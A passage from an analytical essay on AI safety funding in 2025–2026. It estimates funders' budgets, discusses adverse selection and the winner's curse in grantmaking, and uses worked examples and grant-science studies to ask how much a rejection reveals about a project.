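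A larger possible overlap involves Dustin Moskovitz, whose money is the main source of Coefficient Giving's budget. He also provided $29 million of the SFF's 2026 round and pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. It is unclear from Manifund's bulletin whether Coefficient Giving's $1 billion includes any of this money.

The bigger problem is that the rows measure different things. Astralis said it would raise or otherwise mobilise about $100 million in 2026, but it aimed to grant $100 million in 2027. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI. It had not published a list of these grants by 1 November, and Manifund's estimate for the year is nearly twice the $130 million figure.

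Coefficient Giving's row has a similar problem. The $409 million for 2025 combines two public grant lists, one of which covers catastrophic risks more broadly. Coefficient Giving itself reports $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building that year. For 2026, the two lists contained 88 grants worth $287 million by the start of November. They omitted $160 million for an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $10 million for a new institute. With these three grants, outsiders can trace about $527 million, a little more than half of the expected $1 billion.

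If we add the SFF's recommendations and the amounts BlueDot and Manifund had recorded by November, the traceable money comes to about $600 million, or a third of the table's total. The rest consists mostly of plans, targets and estimates, though the money may well exist, since the year was not over and funders often publish grants late.

A summer edition of the bulletin adds up to about $1.78 billion for 2026, only 4% less than the earlier total, although the estimates for individual funders changed much more. Manifund cut its figure for Longview from $350 million to $200 million, roughly doubled its figures for the SFF and Lightcone Commons, and added Astralis. Its first Longview estimate was based on a running total on Longview's website, which had risen by $177 million in about six months. Manifund doubled that increase to cover a full year.

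The figures in the SFF's row are among the most reliable because they are actual results. After Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder, the SFF recommended $63.1 million across 115 grants in its main round, more than twice the upper end of its advance estimate.

### Where the evidence runs out

The surveys and totals show that funders had far more money for AI safety in 2026 than in 2023 and that experienced people were scarce, but they do not measure the funding gap. The $86 million figure for 2024 covers a different group of organisations. An essay from around the end of 2024, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, lists several organisations that could use more money, as a rough lower bound on what a donor could do with $10 million. Its author had reviewed applications for the SFF and expected that more work would turn up better options.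 This is credible evidence of some unmet need in 2024, but nobody has published a comparable figure for 2026, when the debate was mostly about how to spend the new money.

The evidence is a little better on which kinds of work lack funding. The leaders at the 2026 summit chose up to three of 14 types of work that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy ranked near the top, while technical safety research ranked tenth, chosen by only 15%. This fits the point in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that Coefficient Giving's constraints on how it positions itself keep it from supporting whole groups of projects. By Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving provided 72% of the money in 2025 and will provide about 54% in 2026. Work it avoids could therefore draw on $157 million from other funders in 2025 and perhaps $850 million in 2026. It is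 unknown whether those funders like such work any better, and the leaders were ranking priorities rather than describing good proposals that had failed to get funding.

Funding totals are least informative about early-stage projects, because large grants dominate them. McAleese found that Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000, ten times the LTFF's. The 2026 total includes a single grant of $160 million, while BlueDot's 1,276 grants across all years come to about $9 million.

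Many of the largest funders also choose their own grantees. The OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety, Astralis does not take unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic doesn't answer most proposals. Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had no open application in November. These five account for $690 million of the 2026 total. Apart from Coefficient Giving, which has some open calls, the funders that take general applications expect to give about $142 million, or 8% of the total. That $142 million is a better measure than the full $1.85 billion of the money available to someone without connections who is looking for a first grant. No one has yet surveyed a representative sample of such people about whether they found funding.

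## What a rejection says about a project's quality

A donor who comes across a project that other funders rejected has to guess whether those funders ran short of money or found something wrong with it.

### Adverse selection

In August 2023, new grantmakers were appearing and some rich donors wanted to choose their own grants. Linchuan Zhang welcomed them in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023), but warned that if they heard of an unfunded project through the usual effective altruism channels, there was a fair chance that other funders had already examined and rejected it, sometimes for private reasons. Projects that informed funders have passed over tend to be worse than they look to the next funder, a problem called adverse selection. The warning applies less to a project that a donor hears of through a very private network, because its founders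 are less likely to have applied anywhere.

Linch gave examples, mostly from the LTFF, and changed or merged details to hide who was involved. In one, an academic applied for money for what they described as a new line of research. None of the fund's managers knew the field, so Linch found a respected scientist in a neighbouring one, who said the work was a common line of inquiry there. In another, a colleague had heard rumours about an applicant with a promising proposal. Linch investigated and found enough problems with the person's integrity or character that he would not recommend a grant. He gave plagiarism, faked data and broken contracts as examples of such problems. A donor who read only the two proposals would have known none of this. Other funders or private donors later paid for many of the projects on his list.

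Some donors told an LTFF manager that they had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would fund them, and they could do it faster. The LTFF had already rejected several of these projects.

The suspicions were sometimes wrong. Linch had minor concerns about one applicant's history. While he investigated, another funder paid for the project, apparently without the same checks. He later became fairly sure that nothing had been wrong.

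He also chose his examples partly because they were interesting or involved possible harm. He wrote that the LTFF and other funders reject projects mainly because they don't expect the results to justify the cost. A donor can more reasonably disagree with that judgement than with a finding of faked data. But rejected applicants and outsiders seldom learn which kind of reason applied. Linch thought that publishing reasons would often be unwise or unethical, since it could expose confidential information, humiliate people with little power and discourage good applicants. A new donor therefore can't easily tell whether other funders never saw a project, rejected it for a bad reason, rejected it for a reason the donor doesn't care about, or were right to reject it.

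More recent testimony supports the idea that informed funders know things others don't. In the 2026 discussion of Coefficient Giving's shortage of grantmakers, Luke Muehlhauser, who works there, said he had specific information that made him doubt some organisations in the SFF's latest round. He wondered whether evaluators with more time and context would have chosen them. He didn't name them, so outsiders can't check whether he was right.

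### The winner's curse

Donors can overpay for a project even if nobody is hiding information. When several funders judge the same project, the one that values it most is the most likely to fund it and also the most likely to have overestimated it, an effect called the winner's curse.

Suppose five equally well-informed funders score a project on the LTFF's scale, and each needs a score of 2.5 to approve it. They give it 1.0, 1.6, 2.0, 2.2 and 3.2. The first four reject it and the fifth funds it. If their errors are random, the best estimate of the project's quality is the average, 2.0, so by that estimate the fifth funder has made a grant below its own bar.

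A central warning to new grantmakers in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (Stein-Perlman, 2026) is that a funder should think less of a project everyone else declined if the other funders know something it doesn't. These projects matter because a funder's decision changes what happens only if nobody else would have paid. (LARPing is live-action role-playing, and Stein-Perlman admits that many of his points come from reasoning rather than experience.)

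A similar error affects a funder with no rivals. Stein-Perlman notes that if a funder picks the projects that look best from a large pile, they will usually be good but worse than they look, and the gap grows as the evaluations become less reliable. He advises discounting projects that look great on uncertain evidence. But if the worst outcome is a wasted grant, uncertainty also has an upside, because the project may turn out much better than expected.

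His remedy for the winner's curse is to ask the other funders what they know. Austin Chen of Manifund replied to Linch that his organization had made about 20 grants and checked with the LTFF or Lightspeed on only two. He thought checking was worthwhile for grants above roughly $50,000, but that for smaller ones it would interrupt the grantmakers and delay the applicant's money. Caleb Parikh said that the LTFF and one Open Philanthropy team had compared notes fairly regularly for about a year, but that data protection made this difficult for most applications.

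One critic in the same discussion objected that a private network would spread subjective opinions that applicants could neither see nor answer, and thought most of Linch's examples called either for a public statement or for each funder to make up its own mind. Linch agreed that the LTFF should not tell other funders merely that a proposal had missed its bar, or pass on its opinion of published research they could read themselves. But he did want to share judgements about character and unpublished work, and judgements from experts the other funder was unlikely to know. If funders share verdicts rather than facts that let each reach its own decision, three rejections may reflect only one judgement.

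### How much should a rejection count?

An invented example makes the inference easier to follow. Suppose that 1,000 people apply to a fund and 20% of their projects are good, meaning above some fixed bar. The fund accepts 80% of the good projects and 10% of the bad ones. It therefore rejects 40 good projects and 720 bad ones, and the share of its rejections that are good is

40 ÷ (40 + 720) = 5.3%.

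If all 760 then apply to a second fund that makes errors at the same rates, independently of the first, it rejects 8 of the good projects and 648 of the bad ones. Only 1.2% of the projects that both funds rejected are good.

Now suppose the first fund is short of money and accepts only 40% of the good projects and 2% of the bad ones. It rejects 120 good projects and 784 bad ones, so 13.3% of the projects it rejects are good. The last row of the table adds a second fund with the same shortage.

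| Who rejected the project | Good projects | Bad projects | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fund with enough money | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |
| Two such funds, judging independently | 8 | 648 | 1.2% |
| One fund short of money | 120 | 784 | 13.3% |
| Two funds short of money, judging independently | 72 | 768 | 8.6% |

A rejection is weaker evidence against a project when the fund is short of money. For example, if there is one good project for every four bad ones, and a fund with enough money rejects 20% of the good projects and 90% of the bad ones, its rejection multiplies the odds that a project is good by 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22, taking them from 1:4 to 1:18. If a fund short of money rejects 60% of the good projects and 98% of the bad ones, its rejection multiplies the odds by about 0.61, taking them to about 1:6.5. For the same reason, if the LTFF's managers judged equally well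 throughout, a rejection from September 2023, when the bar peaked, is weaker evidence against a project than one from early 2022.

Even in the shortage, about 87% of the rejected projects are bad, as a sceptic could truthfully point out. A fundraiser could just as truthfully say that the fund rejected 60% of all the good projects it saw.

None of these inputs is an estimate of how real funders perform, and we can't tell from an acceptance rate alone how many good projects a fund turns away. The fund with enough money accepts 24% of its applications, close to the LTFF's 23.7% of fully evaluated applications in 2023–24, but other inputs would give the same rate. If 40% of the projects were good, and the fund accepted 52.5% of those and 5% of the rest, it would also accept 24%, and a quarter of the projects it rejected would be good.

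### When funders agree because they talk

The drop from 5.3% to 1.2% depends on the second fund judging independently. If it instead copies the first fund half the time and judges independently the other half, it rejects 24 of the 40 good projects and 684 of the 720 bad ones, so 3.4% of the projects rejected by both funds are good. If it always copies, the second rejection adds no information.

Funders in AI safety fall somewhere between these extremes. The LTFF and Open Philanthropy exchanged information, and for a time one person chaired the LTFF while working for Open Philanthropy. But Oliver Habryka said in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* that he disagreed with many of Open Philanthropy's decisions. Rejection by both Habryka and Open Philanthropy would therefore be stronger evidence of a weak project than rejection by two close colleagues, because Habryka and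 Open Philanthropy often disagreed.

Funders with similar backgrounds may also make the same mistake without consulting each other. Linch raised this as an objection to his own argument. He wrote that well-coordinated grantmakers might be more likely to make the same errors, so a network of independent funders could catch unusual projects that the others overlook.

Some evidence of shared blind spots comes from inside the largest funder, Coefficient Giving. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), written by one of its grantmakers, calls it surprising how many important areas few people there had spent much time on, even after a decade of grantmaking. Mendel (2025) wrote in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that if his team wasn't funding something readers wanted funded, there was a good chance the team lacked the time to think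 about it or the expertise to tell good proposals from bad.

A reader of Mendel's post went further: after three calls with Coefficient Giving, he thought that most of its grantmakers lacked the technical understanding to judge work on the hardest parts of alignment. He guessed that this persisted because most people who could explain these problems to them were also asking for money, which made the conversations awkward. He favours a particular kind of research, but his opinion is consistent with what Mendel said about expertise.

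If a funder can't tell good work from bad in some field, its rejections there contain almost no information about quality. Suppose it accepts 20% of the good projects and 20% of the bad ones. Then the share of good projects is the same among its rejections as among all applicants. A donor who knows the field well should therefore give little weight to a refusal from a funder who doesn't.

### Funding rejected projects anyway

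Chen accepted that adverse selection exists but doubted that Manifund should put much effort into avoiding it. He compared grants to university admissions and to investments in very young companies. A university wants a high average among its students, so every weak admission lowers it. An investor can do well despite 99 failures if the hundredth company becomes enormous, so the main worry is missing that company. Chen thought grants for humanity's long-run future were more like the investments, though he conceded that impact is harder to measure than profit and that a record with few bad grants might help with fundraising.

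If every project in the invented example costs the same and bad projects achieve nothing, funding all 760 rejected projects pays off when the average good project is worth more than 19 times its cost, because one in 19 of them is good. The threshold is about 7.5 times for projects rejected by the fund short of money, and 82 times for projects rejected by two independent funds with enough money. Chen's approach is therefore much easier to defend during a shortage than after several well-funded funders have rejected a project.

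The quality of the best projects also matters. Stein-Perlman calculates that finding a $1 million project ten times as good as the bar, and funding it instead of one at the bar, adds $9 million of value. Stopping a $1 million grant to a project half as good as the bar adds only $500,000. If a few of the 40 good projects are exceptional, failing to fund them may lose more value than all the mistakes near the bar combined.

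Jeff Kaufman, another participant in the 2023 discussion, pointed out that an investor can lose only the money invested, while a grant can do harm. A funder might support someone whose outreach is combative and unconvincing, or someone careless with dangerous information. Chen replied with two imaginary portfolios of 100 projects:

| Outcomes among 100 projects | Total if a funder supports all of them |
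|---|---|
| One gains 1,000, four lose 100 each, the rest do nothing | +600 |
| Two gain 1,000 each, three lose 1,000 each, the rest do nothing | −1,000 |

In the first portfolio, screening out all four harmful projects helps only if the process keeps the one great project more than 60% of the time. In the second, screening is essential. Chen's intuition was that the best projects do far more good than the worst do harm, and often don't look especially promising at first. He gave the example of Manifold, a forecasting site he helped start. The start-up programme Y Combinator and an effective altruism programme in the Bahamas both turned it down before Scott Alexander gave it a grant.

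One success that two selectors missed doesn't tell us how many of their other rejections would have succeeded. Chen's totals also leave out the cost of the grants. When money is scarce, a funder that supports 95 projects that have no effect has to turn down others. The unilateralist's curse, which Linch mentions, makes harmful projects harder to stop as the number of funders grows, because a project needs only one optimistic funder to go ahead.

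### Five refusals for one organisation

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for AI regulation. By mid-2025 it had stopped operating because it could no longer pay its staff. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the LTFF, the SFF and Macroscopic had all turned it down. In the invented example, only about one in 7,400 projects rejected by five well-funded, independent funders would be good. The replies Green-Lowe published show why that figure doesn't apply to real organisations.

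Open Philanthropy told him that it had an especially high bar for lobbying groups, because political sensitivities and less favourable tax rules make donations to them scarce. It also doubted his group's political skills. Longview said there were more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund. One SFF evaluator had mainly deferred to people in Washington, and another had found too many excellent policy organisations to make room for them all. The LTFF and Macroscopic gave no specific reasons. So the refusals were only partly about the quality of the group's work. Some reflected a shortage of money, and at least one relied on other people's opinions.

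Green-Lowe's larger complaint was that AI safety funders judge governance grants informally. He had spent five years helping American counties award grants for homelessness services, using written rules that assigned points for each result. A programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to three for getting its clients health insurance, and the scores were public. He found nothing comparable among the five AI safety funders, and argued that without such rules grantmakers could favour whatever felt familiar. By his count, their staff included almost four people with a research background for every one with experience in political advocacy. If he is right, the five refusals may partly reflect a shared preference for research.

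He sent the funders drafts before publishing. Several corrected factual errors, but he thought none of them answered his main criticism. Some of their views are nevertheless on record:

- One LTFF manager told him he doubted that any functioning fund had formal criteria, and said the LTFF deliberately employed people with different principles.
- Another had once suggested comparing projects by how much each dollar reduced the chance of catastrophe. He had since concluded that such estimates were very hard to get right, and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best judgement.
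- A grantmaker worried that applicants would chase the points. If lobbyists earned credit for meetings with Congress, they might arrange hundreds of useless ones.

Green-Lowe answered the last point by saying that a fund could also score the quality of the meetings, and that staff could overrule the total score if they explained why.

Some funders have also described what they look for. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance listed criteria including the applicant's track record, awareness of risks and cost-effectiveness, but Open Philanthropy said staff would weigh them as a whole. The ARM Fund says its grantmakers look for a clear explanation of how a project would reduce risk, but may fund a sufficiently promising project without one. These criteria show applicants what a funder cares about, but not how strong a project has to be.

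Green-Lowe had an obvious interest, since he was writing about funders that had refused him. He argues persuasively that applicants can't learn much from a rejection letter that gives no reasons, but it is less clear that scoring rules would pick better projects. He also argued that AI governance offers very little feedback on which grants worked, and without feedback a fund can't tell whether its points measure the right things. Stein-Perlman, who puts numbers on almost everything, thinks most people's rough calculations are much worse than their intuition. Written rules would at least make a rejection easier to interpret, because the next donor could see whether an applicant lost points for weak results or for something that donor considers unimportant.

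### People who never apply

The projects discussed so far were all submitted to a fund and rejected. People who expect a rejection may not apply, and then no fund has a record of their project.

Suppose word of the shortage in the invented example spreads, and half of the 200 people with good projects take other jobs instead of applying. Everyone with a bad project still applies. The fund now rejects 60 good projects and 784 bad ones. Including the 100 whose owners didn't apply, 160 good projects lack money, up from 120. But only 7% of the rejected projects are good, down from 13%, so anyone studying the rejections would think the problem had become smaller. If people with bad projects stayed away instead, the rejected projects would be better on average, but the number of good projects without money would stay the same.

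*Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* gives some direct evidence of hidden demand. In it, the Manifund regrantor who supported Rob Long takes credit for getting three people, including Long, to ask for funding at all. The regrantor also backed two projects that Open Philanthropy had more or less passed on, and says the grants might otherwise have been missed. Three people are too few to estimate how many others never applied.

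People may also misjudge what a funder wants. In November 2024, Muehlhauser wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that he was seeing more and more misconceptions about what Open Philanthropy's catastrophic risks team did and didn't fund. Someone who wrongly believes that a funder avoids their subject has no reason to send it a proposal. Unclear standards can also lead people to pursue projects they would otherwise have avoided. Green-Lowe said that if he had known in 2023 what donors expected, there was a good chance he would have declined to build up his organisation.

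Applicants may also ask for less than they could use. Mendel describes a researcher, Jason Gross, who wanted $10,000 of computing time for an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger, and after several conversations gave Gross and his colleague Rajashree Agrawal $1 million for an ambitious project in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that programs behave correctly. They founded a company, Theorem, and said they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. Mendel was recruiting grantmakers when he told this story, so he had a reason to choose a striking case. Still, anyone estimating the need for funding from requests made before those conversations would have counted $10,000.

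### Neglected work, or few good proposals?

Low funding for a subject doesn't show that funders have been rejecting good work in it, because they may have received hardly any competent proposals. Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote before its 2025 call for research that the organisation had given the subject too little attention because it had too few grantmakers. But when he and his colleagues tried to find out what they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

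Coefficient Giving described the same problem in 2026. It wanted to fund dozens of new projects, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies and better technology for verifying international agreements. Many important gaps had attracted no good applications, so it was looking for founders itself. These gaps are not evidence that funders rejected good projects, and more money for the existing applicants would not have filled them.

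Receiving few proposals doesn't prove that few people could do the work, since capable people may not apply if they think no money is available. One of Mendel's colleagues said their team received better applications on interpretability and theory because Mendel knew enough to describe the projects they wanted and to advise applicants. If the colleague had written those parts of the call for proposals, the team might have received weaker applications and concluded that those research areas were less promising.

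Lobbying seems to have had good projects but too little money, the opposite of Favaloro's problem. When Open Philanthropy refused to fund Green-Lowe's group, it told him that several organisations were now doing great work in AI safety advocacy and there were not enough donors to fund them all. Muehlhauser explained in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that Open Philanthropy had also put most of its AI policy money into developing talent and basic knowledge rather than advocacy for specific measures. A lobbying group could therefore be good and still fall outside what its largest potential donor usually funded.

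Funders could separate these explanations by publishing, for each subject, how many proposals they received, how many they considered competent and how many of those they funded. If they received 50 proposals on a subject, judged 30 competent and funded five, they left 25 competent proposals unfunded, but if the five they funded were the only competent ones, they left none. If they received just three proposals, they would learn more by advertising a budget for the subject and seeing who applied.

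## Following rejected projects to see what happened

A project can go ahead even after a funder rejects it, so measuring how much good work a funder's rejections prevented requires following the applicants for a year or two to see what they did. Hardly anyone has done this in AI safety. Science funders keep much larger records, and researchers have used them to compare applicants who barely won a grant with those who barely missed one.

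### What can follow a rejection

| Outcome | Example | What the rejection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Funded elsewhere | Another funder pays the same amount a few weeks later | Little, if that funder had money to spare |
| Done unpaid | A researcher finishes the paper in the evenings | The researcher's income, and usually some speed |
| Reduced | Two people attempt what four had planned | The part they dropped |
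| Delayed | A second application succeeds nine months later | Nine months, which matters most for urgent work |
| Absorbed by an employer | A company or university hires the applicant to do similar work | Perhaps nothing, or perhaps the freedom to publish |
| Abandoned | The applicant takes an unrelated job | The whole project |

Only some of these outcomes are losses. Even an abandoned project is a loss only if it was worth more than what the applicant did instead. Outcomes can also overlap, since a project may restart late and at half the size, so a researcher should record dates and amounts as well as outcome labels.

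A rejected project that gets funding elsewhere can still displace another one. Suppose one fund rejects a project and a second pays for it with $40,000 from a fixed budget. The second fund then has $40,000 less for its other applicants, and one of them may go unfunded. A study that follows only the first fund's applicants would miss that loss.

### The evidence in AI safety

Bergal estimated that about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy, the only published figure for the overlap between two AI safety funders. At that rate, Open Philanthropy would have received applications from only about one in ten of the higher-rated applicants the LTFF rejected. Bergal chaired the LTFF and worked for Open Philanthropy, but this helped applicants less than one might expect. In the September 2023 question session that Linch opened, Caleb Parikh said his impression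 was that Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to evaluating good applications that the LTFF couldn't afford. The two funders were working out a way for Open Philanthropy to look at some of them without being obliged to.

The other 90 people may still have had options, such as applying to the SFF or Manifund, or looking for a job. Open Philanthropy also funded some researchers it had found on its own, and Bergal thought it might support some of the MATS graduates who were waiting for LTFF money.

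The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) referred a few projects to private funders. Its *May 2021* (2021) report mentions two, worth $120,000. The fund referred two more in late 2021 and, according to Zhang and colleagues, at least two in the eleven months to March 2024, during which it declined 666 applications.

In EA Funds' August 2023 appeal, Linch highlighted nine grants by the LTFF and the Infrastructure Fund and wrote that at least some were unlikely to have found money elsewhere, though any particular one had "a fairly high probability" of getting funded in some form anyway. Both statements can be true. If each grant had a 70% chance of finding other money, independently of the rest, there would be only a 4% chance that all nine would find it, and on average about three would not. But EA Funds chose these grants to impress donors, and projects that impress donors presumably have a better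 chance of finding other money than those near the funding bar.

An applicant's need can change quickly. In one case, a biosecurity researcher asked the LTFF for a one-year stipend and found outside funding for most of that year while the managers were still evaluating the request. The researcher then asked for only the remainder, and the LTFF paid $17,000. If the fund had rejected the original application, a list of rejections would have shown a full year's stipend as unmet need, although the researcher lacked only $17,000.

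### Evaluations of past grants

Outsiders have followed some of the people the LTFF accepted. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked for the results of 23 grants worth $803,650, at least two years after the fund made them. He searched the web and two forums for each grantee. He judged that 11 grants had done at least as well as expected and six had not. He found very little information about the remaining six, which received 36% of the money. Between 48% and 74% of the grants therefore succeeded, depending on how those six turned out.

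Sempere first took a lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that the grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. *Review of past grants* found no mention online of a video game about the difficulty of switching off an AI system, almost two years after EA Funds approved $100,000 for it in July 2022. That is a reason to ask the developer what happened, but, as with Sempere's grants, it doesn't prove that there was no game. Missing information would be a bigger problem for anyone tracing rejected applicants, because those applicants have no funder to report to.

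Two of Sempere's cases also suggest what would have happened if the LTFF had rejected them. The organiser of a community centre in Moscow told him that the LTFF's $50,000 had kept it running until 2020, when it became financially independent. The LTFF also gave Robert Miles $39,000 for his AI safety videos, but he received money from viewers too, about $12,000 a year by the time of Sempere's review. Miles might therefore have made some of the videos without the grant, so Sempere gave the fund somewhat less than full credit for them.

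EA Funds said in 2023 that it was working with outside investigators to evaluate past grants, but no results appear to be public. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, also evaluated the LTFF that year and decided to rely on the fund in making its recommendations. In 2026, Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* said this evaluation could not be applied to the LTFF's successor, which has a different scope and team. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a follow-up on applicants the LTFF rejected.

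### Counting each project once

Even without such a follow-up, several funders could combine their lists of rejections to estimate how many projects went unfunded, but the same project may appear more than once. *Long-Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) describes how the LTFF and another fund split the cost of Lucius Caviola's two-year research post at Harvard. If both had refused him, his project would have appeared twice on a combined list.

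Suppose Fund X rejects 200 projects, Fund Y 120 and Fund Z 80. X and Y have 20 of these in common, X and Z have 12, and Y and Z have 8. Four projects are on all three lists and are included in each of those overlaps. The number of distinct projects is

200 + 120 + 80 − 20 − 12 − 8 + 4 = 364.

The last step adds 4 because subtracting the three overlaps removes those four projects completely.

A researcher then tries to trace the 364 projects and finds that 104 later got the money they needed, 70 promptly and 34 after a long delay. Another 40 went ahead on a smaller scale, 30 went ahead unpaid, and employers took on 50. The applicants abandoned 100, and the researcher can't trace the remaining 40.

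| What is left after each step | Projects |
|---|---|
| All rejections on the three lists | 400 |
| Distinct projects | 364 |
| Not fully funded later | 260 |
| Abandoned or untraced | 140 |
| Known to be abandoned | 100 |
| Abandoned and above a fixed bar, if a quarter were that good | 25 |

If the applicants also abandoned all 40 untraced projects, and a quarter of those were above the bar, the number of good projects lost rises from 25 to 35. Some of the delayed, reduced and unpaid projects would also be partial losses.

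Removing duplicates matters much less here than following the applicants, though it would matter more if the funders shared more applicants. If the three pairs of funders had 60, 40 and 40 rejected projects in common, including 30 rejected by all three funders, the 400 rejections would come from only 290 projects.

Amounts of money need the same treatment. An applicant who asks two funds for the same $60,000 needs $60,000, while one who asks each for half of a $120,000 budget needs the full $120,000. The researcher also needs a rule for when a revised proposal counts as a new project.

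### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

Tracing rejected applicants shows what they did without a grant, but not what they would have done with one. Comparing them with all successful applicants doesn't solve this, because the successful ones probably had better projects to begin with. A stronger method is to compare applicants who scored just above the funding threshold with those who scored just below it. If luck largely decided who fell on which side, the two groups should be alike except for the money.

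Suppose that 70% of the projects just above the funding line go ahead, and 40% of those just below it do. Then out of every 100 projects funded just above the line, about 30 go ahead because of the grant, and another 40 would have gone ahead without it.

In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied all applications from 1980 to 2000 for the US National Institutes of Health's standard research grants. A grant was worth about $1.7 million, but winning one led to only one more publication over the next five years. This was a 7% increase, which implies about 14 publications without the grant. Jacob and Lefgren thought the small effect was consistent with a competitive market for research funding. If rejected scientists can find other funding, comparing them with winners partly measures the difference between two funding sources, and understates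 the effect of having no funding.

A later team used applications from 1990 to 2005 to compare 561 scientists new to the NIH who had narrowly won a grant with 623 who had narrowly missed one. It found no measurable difference between the groups before the decision. Physics World reported that those who missed out were 13% more likely to disappear from the NIH system over the next ten years. But among those who stayed, 16.1% of the papers the near misses published in the first five years were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, against 13.3% for the narrow winners.

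The near misses could have done better simply because rejection drove out the weaker scientists. To test that, the team removed narrow winners with few highly cited papers until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near misses still did better. Arnout van de Rijt, a sociologist who was not involved, called comparing people on either side of a threshold an excellent strategy. The researchers warned against using their result to justify putting obstacles in front of young scientists, since it describes only those who persevered.

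They also found little sign that other funders made up for the lost grants. Over the first five years, the near misses received $290,000 less per person from the NIH than the winners did, and no more from other sources. The difference in NIH money disappeared over the next five years.

Williams describes another study in *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding*. Applicants just below the line for an early-career award later won half as much grant money over eight years as those just above it, partly because they applied for less. One rejection can therefore keep later projects from ever reaching a funder.

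### How well do reviewers' scores predict success?

The comparison works best when scores near the funding line barely predict which project is better. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* provides some evidence that this is the case. It analyzed funded grants that reviewers had placed in roughly the top 20% of applications. Grants that produced more papers than most had an average percentile score of 9.2, compared with 9.9 for the rest, where lower is better. Scores within each group varied far more than that. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, a grant in the top half for citations would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% if the choice had been random.

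Following rejected projects measures how well reviewers predict results, which is different from how well they agree, since two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. Agreement is also easy to overstate when most applications are rejected. If two managers each approved 24% of applications at random (close to the LTFF's rate for fully evaluated applications in 2023–24), they would reach the same decision 64% of the time (0.24² + 0.76² = 0.64). To learn how much its decisions depend on who reads the application, a fund could have two managers separately score a random sample and check how much their agreement exceeds what chance would produce.

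### What carries over to small grants

The method is easier to apply to AI safety than the results are. An NIH applicant usually has a laboratory, a university and often a salary, while someone who asks the LTFF for six months' living costs may have none of these. Rejection could therefore cause more people to leave AI safety than medical research. It could also cause fewer to leave, because AI companies hire people with similar skills.

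Publications are a poor measure of many AI safety grants, including those for policy advice, training and immigration lawyers. Some effects of applying for academic grants may also not carry over to AI safety grants. *The important thing is not to win, it is to take part* found that scientists who entered a Swiss grant competition published more afterwards whether or not they won, and that receiving the money did not further increase their individual output. Preparing a full research proposal may improve a scientist's plans or bring new collaborators, but an LTFF application that takes under two hours is unlikely to do as much.

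The LTFF's managers may also have adjusted their scores with the threshold in mind, whereas NIH scores come from outside reviewers. If they did, projects just above the threshold would be better than those just below it. A researcher could check for this by looking for an unusual number of scores just above the threshold.

Small samples are another difficulty. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* (Saygitov, 2014) compared winners and losers of a Russian competition in medicine, a sample closer in size to the LTFF's. Of the 149 younger applicants, 24 won. If the question were whether they stayed in their field, comparing the 24 winners with the other 125 would give a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. If a tenth of the 672 applications the LTFF fully evaluated in the eleven months to March 2024 were close to the threshold, there would be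 about 34 on each side and a margin of about 24 points. The fund would need several years of applications to detect anything but a very large effect.

The changes in the LTFF's threshold also allow a comparison between projects with the same score. A project that scored 2.3 would have passed in October 2022 and failed a few months later. Comparing such projects before and after the change would help to show the effect of funding. But FTX's collapse had also made other funding scarcer by then, so the comparison would measure the effect of a rejection during a shortage, not in normal times.

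### The records a study would need

For each application, successful or not, a researcher would need:

- a code for the applicant and one for the project, which match across funders without revealing names;
- the dates of the application, the decision and any payment;
- the amount requested, the smallest useful amount and the amount offered;
- each manager's score before discussion, and the threshold at the time;
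- whether the fund rejected the project, put it on hold or referred it, and whether the main reason was money, quality, legal limits or concern about the applicant;
- what the applicant was doing one and two years later, who paid for it, and whether the project went ahead.

The LTFF had most of the first five items in some form, but probably not the last. Its managers have stepped back, and *Closing the LTFF* says some of them plan to continue part-time at other funders, so it will become harder to reconstruct why they rejected a project. The Transformative AI Fund has a full-time team and could collect all of these items from its first applicants.

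Removing names would not be enough to protect applicants, because in a field this small a colleague could recognise them from the subject, the month and the sum requested. A reason such as "concern about the applicant" could damage a career, especially if it was mistaken. Sempere kept most of his individual evaluations private for similar reasons. He thought a bad review might make researchers feel worse and lead others to treat them poorly, even though most had probably taken a reasonable risk that failed.

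Many LTFF grantees asked for anonymity or for no public report at all. EA Funds made public reports optional for grantees in November 2021, according to an announcement listed on the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Funds* page. Rejected applicants have even less reason to want publicity.

The NIH study used confidential records under US privacy law and published only de-identified data. An AI safety fund could similarly give one researcher access to its records under a confidentiality agreement and publish only totals. It could also write to rejected applicants itself. Asking permission on the application form would be fairer than asking afterwards, when people who had left the field or felt badly treated would be the least likely to reply. If only the applicants who found other work in AI safety replied, the fund would conclude that its rejections had done very little harm.

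## Telling a shortage of money from a shortage of evaluation

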